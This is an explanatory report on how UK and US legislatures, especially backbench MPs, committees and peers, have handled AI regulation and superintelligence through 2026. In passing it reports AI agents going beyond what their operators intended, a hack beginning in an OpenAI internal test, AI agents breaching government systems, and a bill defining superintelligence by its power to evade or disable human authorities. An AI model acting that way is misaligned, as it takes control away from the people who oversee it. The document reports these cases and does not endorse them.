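A group in the European Parliament gets a cohesion score of 1 if all its members vote the same way and 0 if they split equally between yes, no and abstain. The Socialist group scored about 0.9 in the Parliament of 1999 to 2004, which is equivalent to 93% of its members voting together if none abstain. The main European groups were more united at the time than the parties in the US Congress.

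Party discipline in Congress has since risen to a similar level. American studies measure how often members side with their own party, counting only party unity votes, in which a majority of Democrats opposes a majority of Republicans, as the University of Texas' *Party Unity Scores 1954-2002* explains. In 2025 Senate Republicans sided with their party 96% of the time, according to Roll Call, and House Republicans did so more than 90% of the time, according to Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026).

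| Party or group | Published score | Average share voting with their own side |
|---|---|---|
| Labour, House of Commons, 2024–26 | Rice index of 97.3 | 98.7% |
| Republicans, US Senate, 2025 | Party unity of 96% | 96% |
| Republicans, US House, 2025 | Party unity above 90% | Above 90% |
| Socialists, European Parliament, 1999–2004 | Agreement index of about 0.9 | About 93%, if nobody abstained |

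These figures are only roughly comparable, because the American ones leave out every vote on which the parties agreed. The European figure is also old, but Political Capital's more recent *Cracks in the façade of Europe's right-wing unity* also found high unity in the European Parliament's four mainstream groups in the second half of 2024. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Analysing political dynamics in the new European Parliament* covers more than 200 national parties and finds no strict party discipline. Agence Europe reported that the Socialists were the most cohesive group and that two groups on the right, the European Conservatives and Reformists and the Patriots for Europe, were the least cohesive.

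The gap between Westminster and Congress is wider among the members who rebel most than it is on average. Richard Burgon, Labour's most frequent rebel, voted against the whip in fewer than 5% of votes. Vicente Gonzalez, a Texas Democrat who had narrowly held his seat, voted against his party in almost 20%, by Fox News's count.

### Why American parties vote together

American leaders get this unity without most of the British whips' threats, partly by choosing which bills come to a vote. A Speaker seldom brings up a bill that would split the majority, so members who disagree about it don't have to vote against each other. Conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans, once numerous, have also nearly disappeared from Congress, and primary voters punish members who help the other party. Roll Call found that 85.3% of recorded votes in 2025 set the parties against each other, more than ten percentage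 points above the previous record.

Members do much of their bargaining before the final vote. The budget bill that had once contained the AI moratorium passed the Senate by 51 to 50 on 1 July 2025, with the vice-president breaking a tie. Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, voted yes only after she won changes that helped her state, including on food aid. Her vote counts as loyal in a unity score, even though it decided the outcome and she had used it to change the bill.

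The 99–1 vote to delete the moratorium, earlier that day, does not count towards party unity because both parties were on the same side. Party unity figures therefore do not show the rebellion on AI.

House members can also bargain over the "rule", a resolution that sets the terms for debating a bill and has to pass first. In July 2025 about a dozen Republicans blocked three cryptocurrency bills by voting against the rule until their leaders promised to pursue a ban on a digital dollar. A voter's request on AI is more likely to succeed if it reaches a member while leaders are still counting votes, because a member who has already struck a deal will rarely reopen it.

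### How many rebels it takes

Suppose a government has M more voting MPs than all the other parties combined. Each of its MPs who votes against it takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, which cuts the majority by two. An MP who stays away cuts it by one. If *r* government MPs vote against and *a* abstain, and everybody else votes as expected, the government loses when:

*2r + a > M*

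If no MPs abstain, a government is defeated when the number of its MPs voting against it exceeds half its majority. On 24 August 2026 Labour had 403 voting MPs against 236 others, a working majority of 167, according to the Institute for Government's *How big is the Labour government's majority?*. The institute says 83 rebels would be enough, but the government would still win by 320 to 319, so it would take 84. Labour later held Starmer's old seat at a by-election, as Xinhua's *Labour retains former PM's seat in London by-election* (2026) reported, so his departure did not reduce the majority.

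| Labour MPs voting against | Labour MPs abstaining | Other MPs absent | Result for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0 | 0 | Wins 320–319 |
| 84 | 0 | 0 | Loses 319–320 |
| 60 | 48 | 0 | Loses 295–296 |
| 0 | 168 | 0 | Loses 235–236 |
| 84 | 0 | 50 | Wins 319–270 |

Abstaining is easier for a nervous MP, and whips may permit it, but it takes two abstentions to cut the government's majority by as much as one rebel vote. The last row matters more to campaigners who talk only to Labour, because rebels also need the opposition to turn up and vote.

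Democrats will have at least 260 of the 435 seats in the next US House, with two races still undecided on 4 December (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). If every Republican opposed a Democratic bill, 43 to 45 Democrats would have to join them to defeat it, depending on those two races. In the House elected in 2024, where Republicans won 220 seats to 215, three Republicans were enough to defeat their party's bill if every Democrat opposed it. Michele Swers, a professor of government at Georgetown University, told Lee that small factions can "wield a lot of influence" when majorities are that narrow.

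One Democrat will therefore matter less on a party-line bill in 2027 than one Republican did in 2025. But overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House if all members take part, so even united Democrats would need 28 to 30 Republicans.

### The welfare revolt of July 2025

In March 2025 the British government announced plans to save about £5 billion a year on welfare. The largest change would have made it harder to claim the personal independence payment (PIP), the main disability benefit in most of the UK. By 25 June, 127 Labour MPs had signed an amendment to block the welfare bill at its first main vote (Self, 2025, *Latest: 127 Labour MPs sign amendment to block welfare cuts*). Meg Hillier, a senior committee chair, led them.

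The government's working majority was then 165, so 83 rebels voting with a united opposition could have defeated it. If all 127 had done so, it would have lost by 89 votes. Starmer said he would "press ahead", but within days ministers promised that the stricter PIP rules would apply only to new claims after November 2026, and they dropped a freeze on payments to people already receiving a health-related benefit. Hillier then backed the bill.

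Many others still did not. Less than two hours before the vote on 1 July, the disability minister, Stephen Timms, announced that the government would remove the new PIP rules from the bill altogether and wait for a review. The bill passed by 335 votes to 260, with 49 Labour MPs against it, according to the BBC's *Government wins vote on watered-down welfare bill after concessions*. Ministers had given up most of the policy, since the savings of around £5 billion were delayed or gone.

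Rebels had also forced a vote that day on a similar wrecking amendment, which failed by 150 votes to 328. It had the support of 44 Labour MPs, including the two who counted the votes. All 120 Conservatives were absent, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Universal Credit and Personal Independent Payment Bill* (2025), although their party also opposed the bill. The amendment would have passed if another 90 Labour MPs had switched sides, or just 31 if the 118 Conservatives able to take part had voted for it.

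Alex Sobel, who later introduced ControlAI's bill on superintelligence, signed the first amendment but was absent for the vote on the second. Absences are hard to interpret because the Commons does not record whether an MP was protesting, ill or away with the whips' permission.

The revolt succeeded because ministers feared losing and could see who the rebels were. A backbencher's doubts can therefore change a bill without a single rebel vote, if the whips hear about them in time. The effect of one more doubter depends on how many there are already. If ministers need to worry about 83 rebels, the eightieth name on an amendment may persuade them to concede, while the fifth will not. But early signatories make it safer for others to sign. White argued in *Parliament has changed* that the welfare rebels gathered support so quickly that whips found it harder to pick them off individually.

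Constituents were part of this pressure. White described them "jamming" MPs' inboxes with worries about losing benefits, and noted that Labour held 51 seats it had won by 5% of the vote or less. With so many Labour MPs competing for few ministerial jobs, some may also have thought that defending their constituents would help their careers more than pleasing the whips. Cowley had warned in 2024 that threats would become less effective once MPs began to "get grief from constituents". Disability charities and the mayor of London also opposed the cuts, and many of the rebels objected on principle, so nobody can say how many concessions were due to constituents' messages.

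### How far AI is from the threshold

No revolt over AI has come close to the 84 MPs needed. Apart from the welfare bill, Cowley found only one rebellion of more than 20 Labour MPs in the whole session, so any revolt on AI before May 2026 involved at most 20.

ControlAI's May 2026 list of supporters included 25 Labour MPs. If all of them had joined every opposition MP in voting against the government, ministers would still have won by 117. The September letter calling for a ban had more signatories, but they included peers and members of parties other than Labour. Whips have less power in the Lords, where peers defeated the government over AI and copyright in 2025, but the Commons overturned those defeats.

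The one large rebellion outside welfare is an encouraging precedent for letter-writers, although the government was able to ignore it. In January 2026, 26 Labour MPs voted against regulations that strengthened police powers over protests at life sciences sites, which animal-rights campaigners had opposed. The regulations still passed. There was little press coverage, but pressure groups had organised a considerable write-in campaign, so letters may have helped to produce the revolt. It involved about as many Labour MPs as support ControlAI.

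The welfare rebels could bargain because ministers needed their votes to cut benefits. MPs who want a ban on superintelligence also have less leverage because a government that opposes one can do nothing, and Standing Order No. 14 lets it keep the subject off the timetable. Labour MPs would gain leverage if ministers introduced a bill on AI, or a related subject such as cyber security, and wanted it badly enough to accept an amendment. A campaign that had already found 40 or 50 willing Labour MPs by then could win a concession, particularly if others were ready to abstain.

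When nominations for the Labour leadership opened in July 2026, Andy Burnham wrote to the party's MPs asking for their support. He promised that the whips' office would become "our HR department" and that ministers would stop presenting MPs with finished bills (Mahmood, 2026, *Andy Burnham writes letter to all Labour MPs promising a major overhaul*). If he keeps his promises, a constituent could get more from asking an MP to raise AI with ministers while they are drafting a bill than from asking the MP to rebel once it is published.

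## What backbench MPs can do without government support

Backbenchers can get ministers to answer questions, attend debates and explain why they reject an amendment. Using these tools can take an MP anywhere from a few minutes to months. Backbenchers can't change the law unless a majority of MPs agrees, and the government usually controls that majority.

### Questions to ministers

Written questions take an MP very little effort, and a minister normally answers within about a week. On 21 April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied a week later in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government preferred to regulate most AI "at the point of use".

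Under that approach, existing regulators oversee AI where people use it, such as in banks or hospitals, and no new law covers the companies that build the models. The MP had asked about development, so the reply hardly answered the question. The hack that OpenAI disclosed in July began in an internal test, where there was no point of use to regulate.

Oral questions are harder to get. Ministers from each department answer them in the chamber roughly every five weeks, and MPs enter a draw for a place. Those drawn can ask a follow-up without notice, but the exchange may last only a minute, and ministers have stock phrases ready. In May 2026 a questioner in Parliament asked whether the government would change its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services, to deal with new weaknesses that AI had exposed. According to Westminster Brief, the minister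 promised to "keep that under review".

Questions are more useful in a series. If a minister gives the same answer for months and then a different one, the MP knows something has changed and can ask what.

### Debates that end without a decision

MPs can apply for a debate in Westminster Hall, and many get one through a ballot. The MP has to prepare a speech and persuade some colleagues to come. A minister must attend and reply, but there is no vote.

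Iqbal Mohamed opened the debate of 10 December 2025 by asking for an AI bill and perhaps a select committee devoted to AI. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), he spent much of his speech on superintelligence and the danger that developers would lose control of it. So many MPs wanted to speak that the chair limited them to three minutes each. They raised deepfakes, sex discrimination by algorithms, the quality of AI sign language and chatbots that give advice on suicide. These are real problems, but raising them meant the minister could talk about easier subjects than superintelligence.

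Narayan had eight minutes and covered economic growth, chatbots, child abuse images and the work of the government's AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models. He did not mention superintelligence or loss of control. He said that the government "do not speculate" on legislation, and promised only to tell MPs the timing of any consultation.

The debate did get the other parties to take positions. Victoria Collins, for the Liberal Democrats, asked when the AI bill would arrive. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, complained that Labour had repeatedly delayed the binding rules promised in its manifesto, and said the technology secretary had recently suggested there would be no general AI law before the next election. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, said more mildly that the secretary had promised to legislate where she saw a need but had not committed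 to an AI bill. On either account, the government had set no date for the legislation it promised in 2024.

A debate in the main chamber is more prominent. A committee of backbenchers allocates the time and expects applicants to show support from several parties. Ben Lake's party, Plaid Cymru, has only four MPs, so he could not have relied on them alone. Nation.Cymru's *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (2026) announced the 19 November debate more than three weeks ahead, on 26 October.

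According to Davies, Lake planned to ask the government to restrict "runaway machine intelligence", introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems, and use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to lead international talks. His list of incidents was much longer than any Mohamed could have offered 11 months earlier, and included AI agents that had breached government systems in Australia and the United States. Ministers can ignore any vote in such a debate, and by early December they had not promised the binding rules Lake wanted.

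### Select committees

Select committees are groups of backbenchers who examine the work of government departments. Serving on one takes a lot of an MP's time, since members may spend weeks hearing witnesses and arguing over the text of a report. But committees can send for witnesses and documents, and by convention the government replies to their reports within two months.

A committee chair can also put pressure on a minister by letter. On 4 September Onwurah wrote to Narayan, who by then was attending Cabinet as minister for AI, about the OpenAI hack. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the reporting requirements for such incidents were adequate and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. She gave him two weeks to reply and said she would publish his answer. A minister takes more of a risk by replying with a stock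 phrase when the letter contains four precise questions and journalists will read the answer.

Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He left more room for a new law than he had in his April answer, but made no commitments.

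Soon afterwards, on the morning of 13 October, Byrne's committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Officials and the AI Security Institute appeared last in the session, which no backbencher could have arranged alone.

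The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. Seven of its 11 members are Labour MPs, so ministers cannot easily dismiss it as an opposition attack. The members found that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. They listed ten gaps, including:

- no legal power for the government to get access to models
- no duty on companies to report incidents
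- no power to restrict or halt a system
- too little protection for whistleblowers

Companies voluntarily let the AI Security Institute test their models, but the committee warned that this does not guarantee access before release. In October, Narayan had told MPs in his written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the government had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models. His statement unintentionally supported the committee's point, because a government with a legal right of access would have had less to negotiate.

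The committee proposed targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, and it wanted ministers to explain how these would fit together. Its summary did not recommend a ban on superintelligence. The committee also invited evidence on the convention, which volunteers can submit without going through an MP. Voters in places such as Tamworth, Stafford and Witney have an extra reason to ask for a meeting, because their MPs sit on the committee.

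By convention, the government replies to committee reports within two months, but it can miss this deadline. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its 20 recommendations included duties on AI developers and a ban on software that infers people's emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). The government's reply was due by 14 November but had not arrived by 17 November.

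### Amendments to government bills

An MP can propose an addition to a bill that ministers already want to pass, as long as the addition fits the bill's subject. Somebody has to write the clause, and an MP who forces a vote on it may have to defy the whips. Many MPs propose an amendment to get the minister to explain the government's objection, then withdraw it.

One such amendment, new clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, was tabled in March 2026. It would have given the government emergency shutdown powers, so that it could act in a crisis without relying on a company's goodwill. It has not become law. Ministers carried the bill over into the next parliamentary session, and by October it had reached the House of Lords. When Byrne's committee reported in November, it still listed a "power to stop" among the things the government lacked.

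The subject of NC12 came up again on 12 October, when Narayan told MPs that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill to cover "loss of control risks", perhaps by having organisations report near misses. He had not used such language in December. The OpenAI hack is enough to explain the change, so NC12 may have contributed nothing, but a minister in a hurry can at least borrow from a clause someone has already drafted. MPs will get another say if the Lords amend the bill and send it back.

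### Alex Sobel's superintelligence bill

Any MP can also introduce a whole bill, and Alex Sobel did so on Tuesday 8 September 2026. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher ten minutes to argue for a new law in the main chamber. An opponent may speak for another ten, and MPs then decide whether the bill can be introduced. MPs compete for these slots because the chamber is often still busy after question time.

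Parliament lists the bill as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, the title Stan gives. ControlAI had published it as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and some lawyers and journalists kept using that title.

Sobel's bill would ban developing, deploying or operating a superintelligent system in the UK, and offenders could face large fines or prison. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill defines such a system by the damage it could do to national security by evading or disabling the human authorities responsible. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's American bill defines it mainly by how well it performs compared with humans. Sobel's definition is less likely to cover today's products by accident, but it is harder to apply because a regulator would have to judge what a system could do before anyone had built it. Sobel's bill partly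 deals with this by providing for precursors to be monitored and restricted.

Even a perfect British ban would have limited reach. Byrne's committee pointed out that American and Chinese firms, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The most important clause is therefore the one that would require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Andy Burnham to support the bill and pursue an international agreement through the G20. They wanted him to build a "coalition of the willing". The signatories included John McDonnell, on the left of Labour, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. Within days, the government refused to support the bill. Sobel had at least obtained a clear answer, since the government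 had not had to take a position on a ban in Narayan's debate or in his written answer.

### Why these bills rarely become law

Parliament listed Friday 13 November for the bill's second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles. A listing does not guarantee a debate. Twenty MPs who win a ballot at the start of each session get first choice of the Fridays available for private members' bills, and Ten Minute Rule bills come after theirs. Debate stops at 2.30pm, and bills still waiting then can go forward only if nobody objects. A government whip is usually there to object.

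A bill that is debated can still run out of time. Opponents can keep talking until 2.30pm unless at least 100 MPs vote to end the debate, which is hard to arrange because many MPs spend Fridays in their constituencies. A bill that creates significant new public spending also needs a money resolution, which only ministers can propose. In 2018 Theresa May's government withheld one from Afzal Khan's bill on constituency boundaries, and the committee examining it met week after week without being able to consider a clause. Monitoring AI developers would cost money, so Sobel's bill would probably face the same obstacle.

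Private members' bills are most likely to pass when ministers help or at least don't oppose them. David Steel's bill became the Abortion Act 1967 after Harold Wilson's government gave it extra time. Sobel's bill has no such help. It had not become law by early December and will lapse if it doesn't pass by the end of the session.

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights. In the same week in September, he introduced a bill on superintelligence and his committee agreed a report on AI and human rights. Ministers could reject the bill in a sentence, but they were expected to answer the report point by point. The report took many months and involved several other politicians. It covered discrimination, privacy and legal remedies, because a cross-party committee can agree on those more easily than on a ban.

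### Burnham's four principles

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where select committee chairs question the prime minister. Byrne asked how he would protect the country from AI systems that were advancing faster than anyone's ability to keep them safe. According to Byrne's account, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham replied with four principles. Humans should keep control of AI and be able to intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside their laboratories. Developers should also build AI for good purposes and keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

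He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

| Date | Government position | Events shortly before or on the day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Regulate most AI at the point of use; no date for a bill | Westminster Hall debate |
| 28 April 2026 | The same | Anthropic's announcement of Mythos; a written question |
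| 16 July 2026 | A "regulation for growth" bill | A question in the Lords |
| September 2026 | No ban; all other options open | OpenAI hack; new prime minister; Sobel's bill; letters from MPs |
| 12 October 2026 | Considering cover for loss of control in the cyber bill | Talks with AI companies and the US government |
| 30 November 2026 | Four principles and a Cabinet committee | Cyberattack on a government department; official warning; committee report; Lake's debate |

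The July entry, from Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows how recently ministers still answered questions about AI legislation by talking about growth.

### What moved the government

Byrne told Burnham that the principles "echo a lot" of his committee's report. Outside checks, incident reports and the ability to step in do all correspond to gaps that the committee had identified 12 days earlier. But Burnham could have put this list together without reading the report. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had also called for outside testing and incident disclosure that month, and Burnham had spoken to him two days before the hearing. Several American bills contain the same ideas.

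When Byrne pressed him, Burnham said his intervention had come from the AI Security Institute, from conversations with people at the AI companies, some of whom wanted governments to step in, and from talks with other leaders. He did not credit MPs or campaigners. The dates support him, although politicians' accounts of their own motives deserve some suspicion, and citing scientists sounds more authoritative than citing backbenchers.

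In a letter to him dated 29 November, the day before he spoke, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that AI might, on its current course, outpace people's ability "to oversee and control" it, though they called this highly uncertain (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way. The Department for Work and Pensions had also just suffered an attack, apparently aided by AI tools. Burnham told the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

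MPs raised loss of control with Narayan in December 2025, before any of this happened, and the government's position did not change. Its language shifted only after July, so incidents and official advice explain most of the change better than parliamentary pressure does. But the incidents also added to that pressure by giving MPs more to ask about and making a five-week committee inquiry seem worthwhile. The change of prime minister may have mattered too.

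Parliament probably influenced when and where Burnham spoke about AI more than what he said. He knew that committee chairs would question him on 30 November, and he said it "felt right" to begin a new conversation about AI in front of them. Without the hearing, he might have waited for the G20 meeting in Miami. Sobel, writing in the summer, and the September letter had urged him to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency, and in September he promised to do so. This is the closest match between a campaign request and government policy. But Britain was due to take over the presidency anyway, and a forum of the largest economies is an obvious place to discuss AI. The compact he wants contains no ban.

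The government's reply to *Guardrails for growth*, due in mid-January 2027, will be better evidence of whether the committee can influence policy. Burnham's principles leave out stronger protection for whistleblowers and new rules on who pays when AI causes harm. If ministers accept either, the committee will have a stronger claim to have done so.

### No commitment to a frontier AI law

Burnham did not promise a law on frontier AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the government will pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in Parliament. The bill covers data centres and requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham also announced an amendment, but it would only commit the government to review whether the rules should apply to its own services. The announcement does not mention the near misses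 and loss of control that Narayan had said in October he was considering. It asks AI companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with testing, so their cooperation remains voluntary.

Ministers could do a little without a new Act. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them make regulations on AI safety, mainly against illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used the power by October, according to Rough's House of Commons Library briefing, *AI safety*. The power looks too narrow for the emergency controls that campaigners want.

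A constituent who meets a sympathetic backbencher this winter could ask the MP to table a written question about one specific gap. It might ask whether the government will amend the cyber bill, before it becomes law, to require the reporting of AI incidents, and if not, when Labour's promised rules for the most powerful models will appear. Narayan has said enough since September that it would be awkward for him to repeat his April answer.

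## The House of Lords

Like backbench MPs, members of the House of Lords can question ministers, open debates and introduce bills, and they get more chances to do so. They also have less to fear from their parties. But the Commons nearly always prevails when the two chambers disagree, so a campaign that persuades the Lords still has to persuade ministers.

### Why peers are freer than MPs

Most peers sit for life and never face an election, and a peer who loses the party whip keeps the seat. Many have finished their careers and do not hope to become ministers. No party has a majority, and more than a quarter of peers, including the bishops and the independents known as crossbenchers, belong to no party.

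Peers who belong to a party usually vote with it. Philip Norton, a political scientist and Conservative peer, called this "cohesion without discipline" in a 2003 article, because peers in the same party mostly agree and the whips have few ways to punish those who don't. The government still often loses votes because other members outnumber its peers. Boris Johnson's government lost 128 votes in the Lords in the 2021–22 session.

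Many peers were appointed for their work outside politics. When the Lords discussed AI regulation on 4 June 2026, the speakers included a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, an astronomer, an Oxford engineering professor and the deputy chairman of a newspaper group, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament.

Lords procedure also helps individual members. In the Commons, the Speaker selects which amendments MPs debate, and ministers can limit the time. Nobody in the Lords has either power, so any peer can propose an amendment that fits a bill's subject, have it debated and ask for a vote. Each oral question gets about ten minutes, and other peers join in. For the week of 16 November 2026, UK Parliament's *Next week in the House of Lords* (2026) listed 14 oral questions, five short debates and three private members' bills, all from opposition peers. None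 was directly about AI, though one question concerned electricity for data centres. When Lord Nagaraju, a Labour peer, asked in October about a regular slot for questions on AI, Lord Ponsonby replied that the procedure committee had no plans for one.

### How the Commons prevails

The Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 allow the Commons to pass most bills without the Lords' consent after a delay of about a year, or one month for bills purely about tax or spending. Governments seldom need these Acts, and last used them to ban hunting with dogs in 2004.

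Peers usually give way much earlier. Under the Salisbury convention, which dates from 1945, they do not vote down a bill that the government promised in its manifesto. The convention would protect a bill containing Labour's promised rules for the most powerful AI models, but it does not require ministers to introduce one. On other bills, the two chambers send amendments back and forth until they agree, a process known as ping-pong. The Lords normally ask the Commons to reconsider once or twice and then accept its decision.

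Unlike the House of Lords, the US Senate can block any bill permanently, and a single senator can delay business with a hold. Senators are also elected by the voters of a state, who can ask for a meeting as constituents. Peers can more easily get a vote on an amendment, though, because the Senate majority leader can use procedure to keep other senators' amendments from coming to a vote.

The Lords' power to delay is more useful for stopping a law than for getting one passed. Campaigners might want the Lords to use it on the government's planned "regulating for growth" bill, which would let companies test products under relaxed rules. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, warned in June that successful tests could lead ministers to switch off the ordinary rules permanently.

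### Baroness Kidron's copyright amendments

Peers pushed hardest on AI in 2025, when they opposed the government over copyright. Developers train models on books, songs and news articles, and the government had proposed to let them do so unless the copyright owner opted out. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher and film director, wanted developers to disclose whose work they had used, so that owners could enforce their rights or sell licences. She proposed this as an amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government bill mostly about other uses of data, and peers defeated the government five times on the issue.

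| Date in 2025 | Votes for Kidron's amendment | Votes against | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 145 | 126 | 19 |
| 12 May | 272 | 125 | 147 |
| 19 May | 289 | 118 | 171 |
| 2 June | 242 | 116 | 126 |
| 4 June | 221 | 116 | 105 |

MPs removed the amendment each time. In May the government argued that it would cost public money, and the Lords traditionally defer to the Commons on spending. Kidron came back with different wording, which she needed in any case because a bill fails if both chambers insist on their own versions and neither offers an alternative. The peers gave up on 11 June, and the bill became law eight days later.

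Ministers agreed to produce an economic assessment and a report on AI and copyright within nine months, and a progress statement before then. They did not accept the duty to disclose. They had a large majority in the Commons and did not want to settle one part of copyright policy before finishing their review of the rest.

The Parliament Acts do not cover bills that start in the Lords, as this one did, so peers could have blocked it by refusing to yield. But they would then have lost everything else in the bill, and most of them accept that an unelected chamber should eventually back down.

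Kidron's side gained more in March 2026, when the government dropped its preference for the opt-out. A minister admitted in July that the old proposals had lacked the support of the creative industry, the technology industry "or indeed of noble Lords", according to Westminster Brief. The minister still would not commit to a legal duty of transparency. Peers deserve some of the credit for the government's change of position, as do the newspapers, publishers and musicians, including Elton John and Paul McCartney, who campaigned against the plan.

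An amendment on superintelligence would start from a weaker position than Kidron's. A large industry supported her, and the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats voted with her. Peers who worry about superintelligence do not yet agree on what to do about it.

### What peers asked about superintelligence

The government had been cautious before these exchanges. In November 2025 a minister could not confirm when an AI bill would come, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). That December, the government said in a written answer that the possible development of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (reproduced by Parallel Parliament).

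| Date in 2026 | Who asked | Request | Government's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Lord Fairfax | Recognise the extinction threat, prevent superintelligence in Britain, champion an international ban | Regulate most AI at the point of use |
| 26 January | Lord Hunt | Talk to other countries about safety controls | Already working with other countries; no comment on future laws |
| 29 January | Lord Hunt | Propose an international moratorium | No commitment |
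| 3 February | Baroness Berger | Say when regulation will come | Will legislate "where necessary" |
| 4 June | Lord Holmes | Introduce an AI law covering every sector | Regulate most AI at the point of use |
| 23 June | Lord Clement-Jones | Champion binding international obligations | Keep a sector-based approach |
| 28 September | Lord Goldsmith | Say what talks are taking place on regulating superintelligence | "Serious risks", but the same approach |

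In the January debate, 12 peers spoke before the minister, and none of them defended the government's approach. Clement-Jones interrupted Lord Leong, the whip replying for the government, to ask whether regulating only the use of AI gave its developers "a free pass". Leong said the government was still working out at which level to regulate (Hansard, 2026). He added that he personally thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in one AI bill.

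Baroness Harding, a Conservative, proposed an inquiry into what AI should be allowed to do, a milder step than a ban. Her model was the 1980s inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which recommended a 14-day limit on research on human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only a couple of days. Harding raised the idea on 8 January, 26 January and 4 June. Westminster Brief records the 26 January exchange, in which Baroness Lloyd, a junior minister, answered by praising the AI Security Institute, although Harding's complaint was that the institute studies only what AI can do.

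Ten peers spoke before the minister in Hunt's debate on a moratorium, and they split about evenly (Parallel Parliament). Hunt pointed out that countries had agreed to limit nuclear weapons during the Cold War and later to ban chemical weapons. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an engineering professor, thought nobody could enforce one.

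Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, argued that superintelligence would be easier to build in secret than a nuclear weapon, so a moratorium would hand the lead to North Korea or terrorists. But three weeks earlier, Lord Goldsmith had noted that advanced AI depends on scarce chips in huge data centres, which governments could monitor. Goldsmith's point is stronger as long as training the best models takes so much hardware, but it would weaken if developers came to need much less. Markham was also arguing against a unilateral moratorium, but Hunt had asked for an international one.

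Some ministers changed the subject. On 3 February, Viscount Colville asked whether Britain might follow California in making developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before they release a model. According to Hansard, Lord Leong replied by describing the government's plans for AI skills and support for small businesses.

The answers hardly changed until the summer's incidents, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. On 7 September, Narayan (2026) described these cases in *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to both chambers, and warned of a "significant risk to public safety and national security" if AI advanced faster than the means to control it. But when Goldsmith, who signed that month's letter calling for a ban, asked about superintelligence, Lord Wood's reply did not use the word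 and was less direct on that point than the written answer of the previous December.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further in November, when he warned MPs of a "dangerous tipping point", as Self reported. His call for an international agreement on human control partly meets Fairfax's third request. The government has not accepted the other two. Peers had given the same warning ten months earlier, though incidents and official advice probably influenced him more.

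### Lord Holmes's AI regulation bill

Lord Holmes, a Conservative, introduced a private member's bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which would have created an AI authority, put principles such as transparency into law and required businesses to appoint an officer responsible for their use of AI. It passed the Lords in May 2024 but lapsed when Rishi Sunak called an election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, but it made no further progress before the session ended. The bill mostly concerned AI in everyday use, so it would have done little to stop anyone building a superintelligence.

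In June 2026 he opened a debate on the case for a bill of this kind. Seventeen peers had about 45 minutes between them to speak. Lord Watson, a Labour supporter of ControlAI's campaign, asked why his party had dropped its promise of binding rules. Lord Young, a Conservative, opposed new regulation because it would favour large companies that can afford lawyers. He also thought AI companies already had a commercial incentive to be safe, citing Anthropic's decision to let the AI Security Institute test Mythos. Watson drew the opposite lesson, because another company might release such a model without asking anyone.

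Lord Harper, a Conservative, pressed Baroness Lloyd on why the government had changed its mind. She answered that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand their own sectors. Holmes then asked what happens in a sector that has no competent regulator. Lloyd did not answer his question, saying only that ministers had to balance consistency against the needs of each sector.

Tarassenko proposed a narrower bill to make the AI Security Institute an independent body with its own legal powers, so that a future government could not quickly close it. The bill did not win a place in the private members' bill ballot. Peers have a better opportunity in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which they can try to amend without winning a ballot. Narayan has said that ministers might use that bill to cover loss of control, so an amendment on the subject would probably be within its scope.

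### The end of hereditary seats

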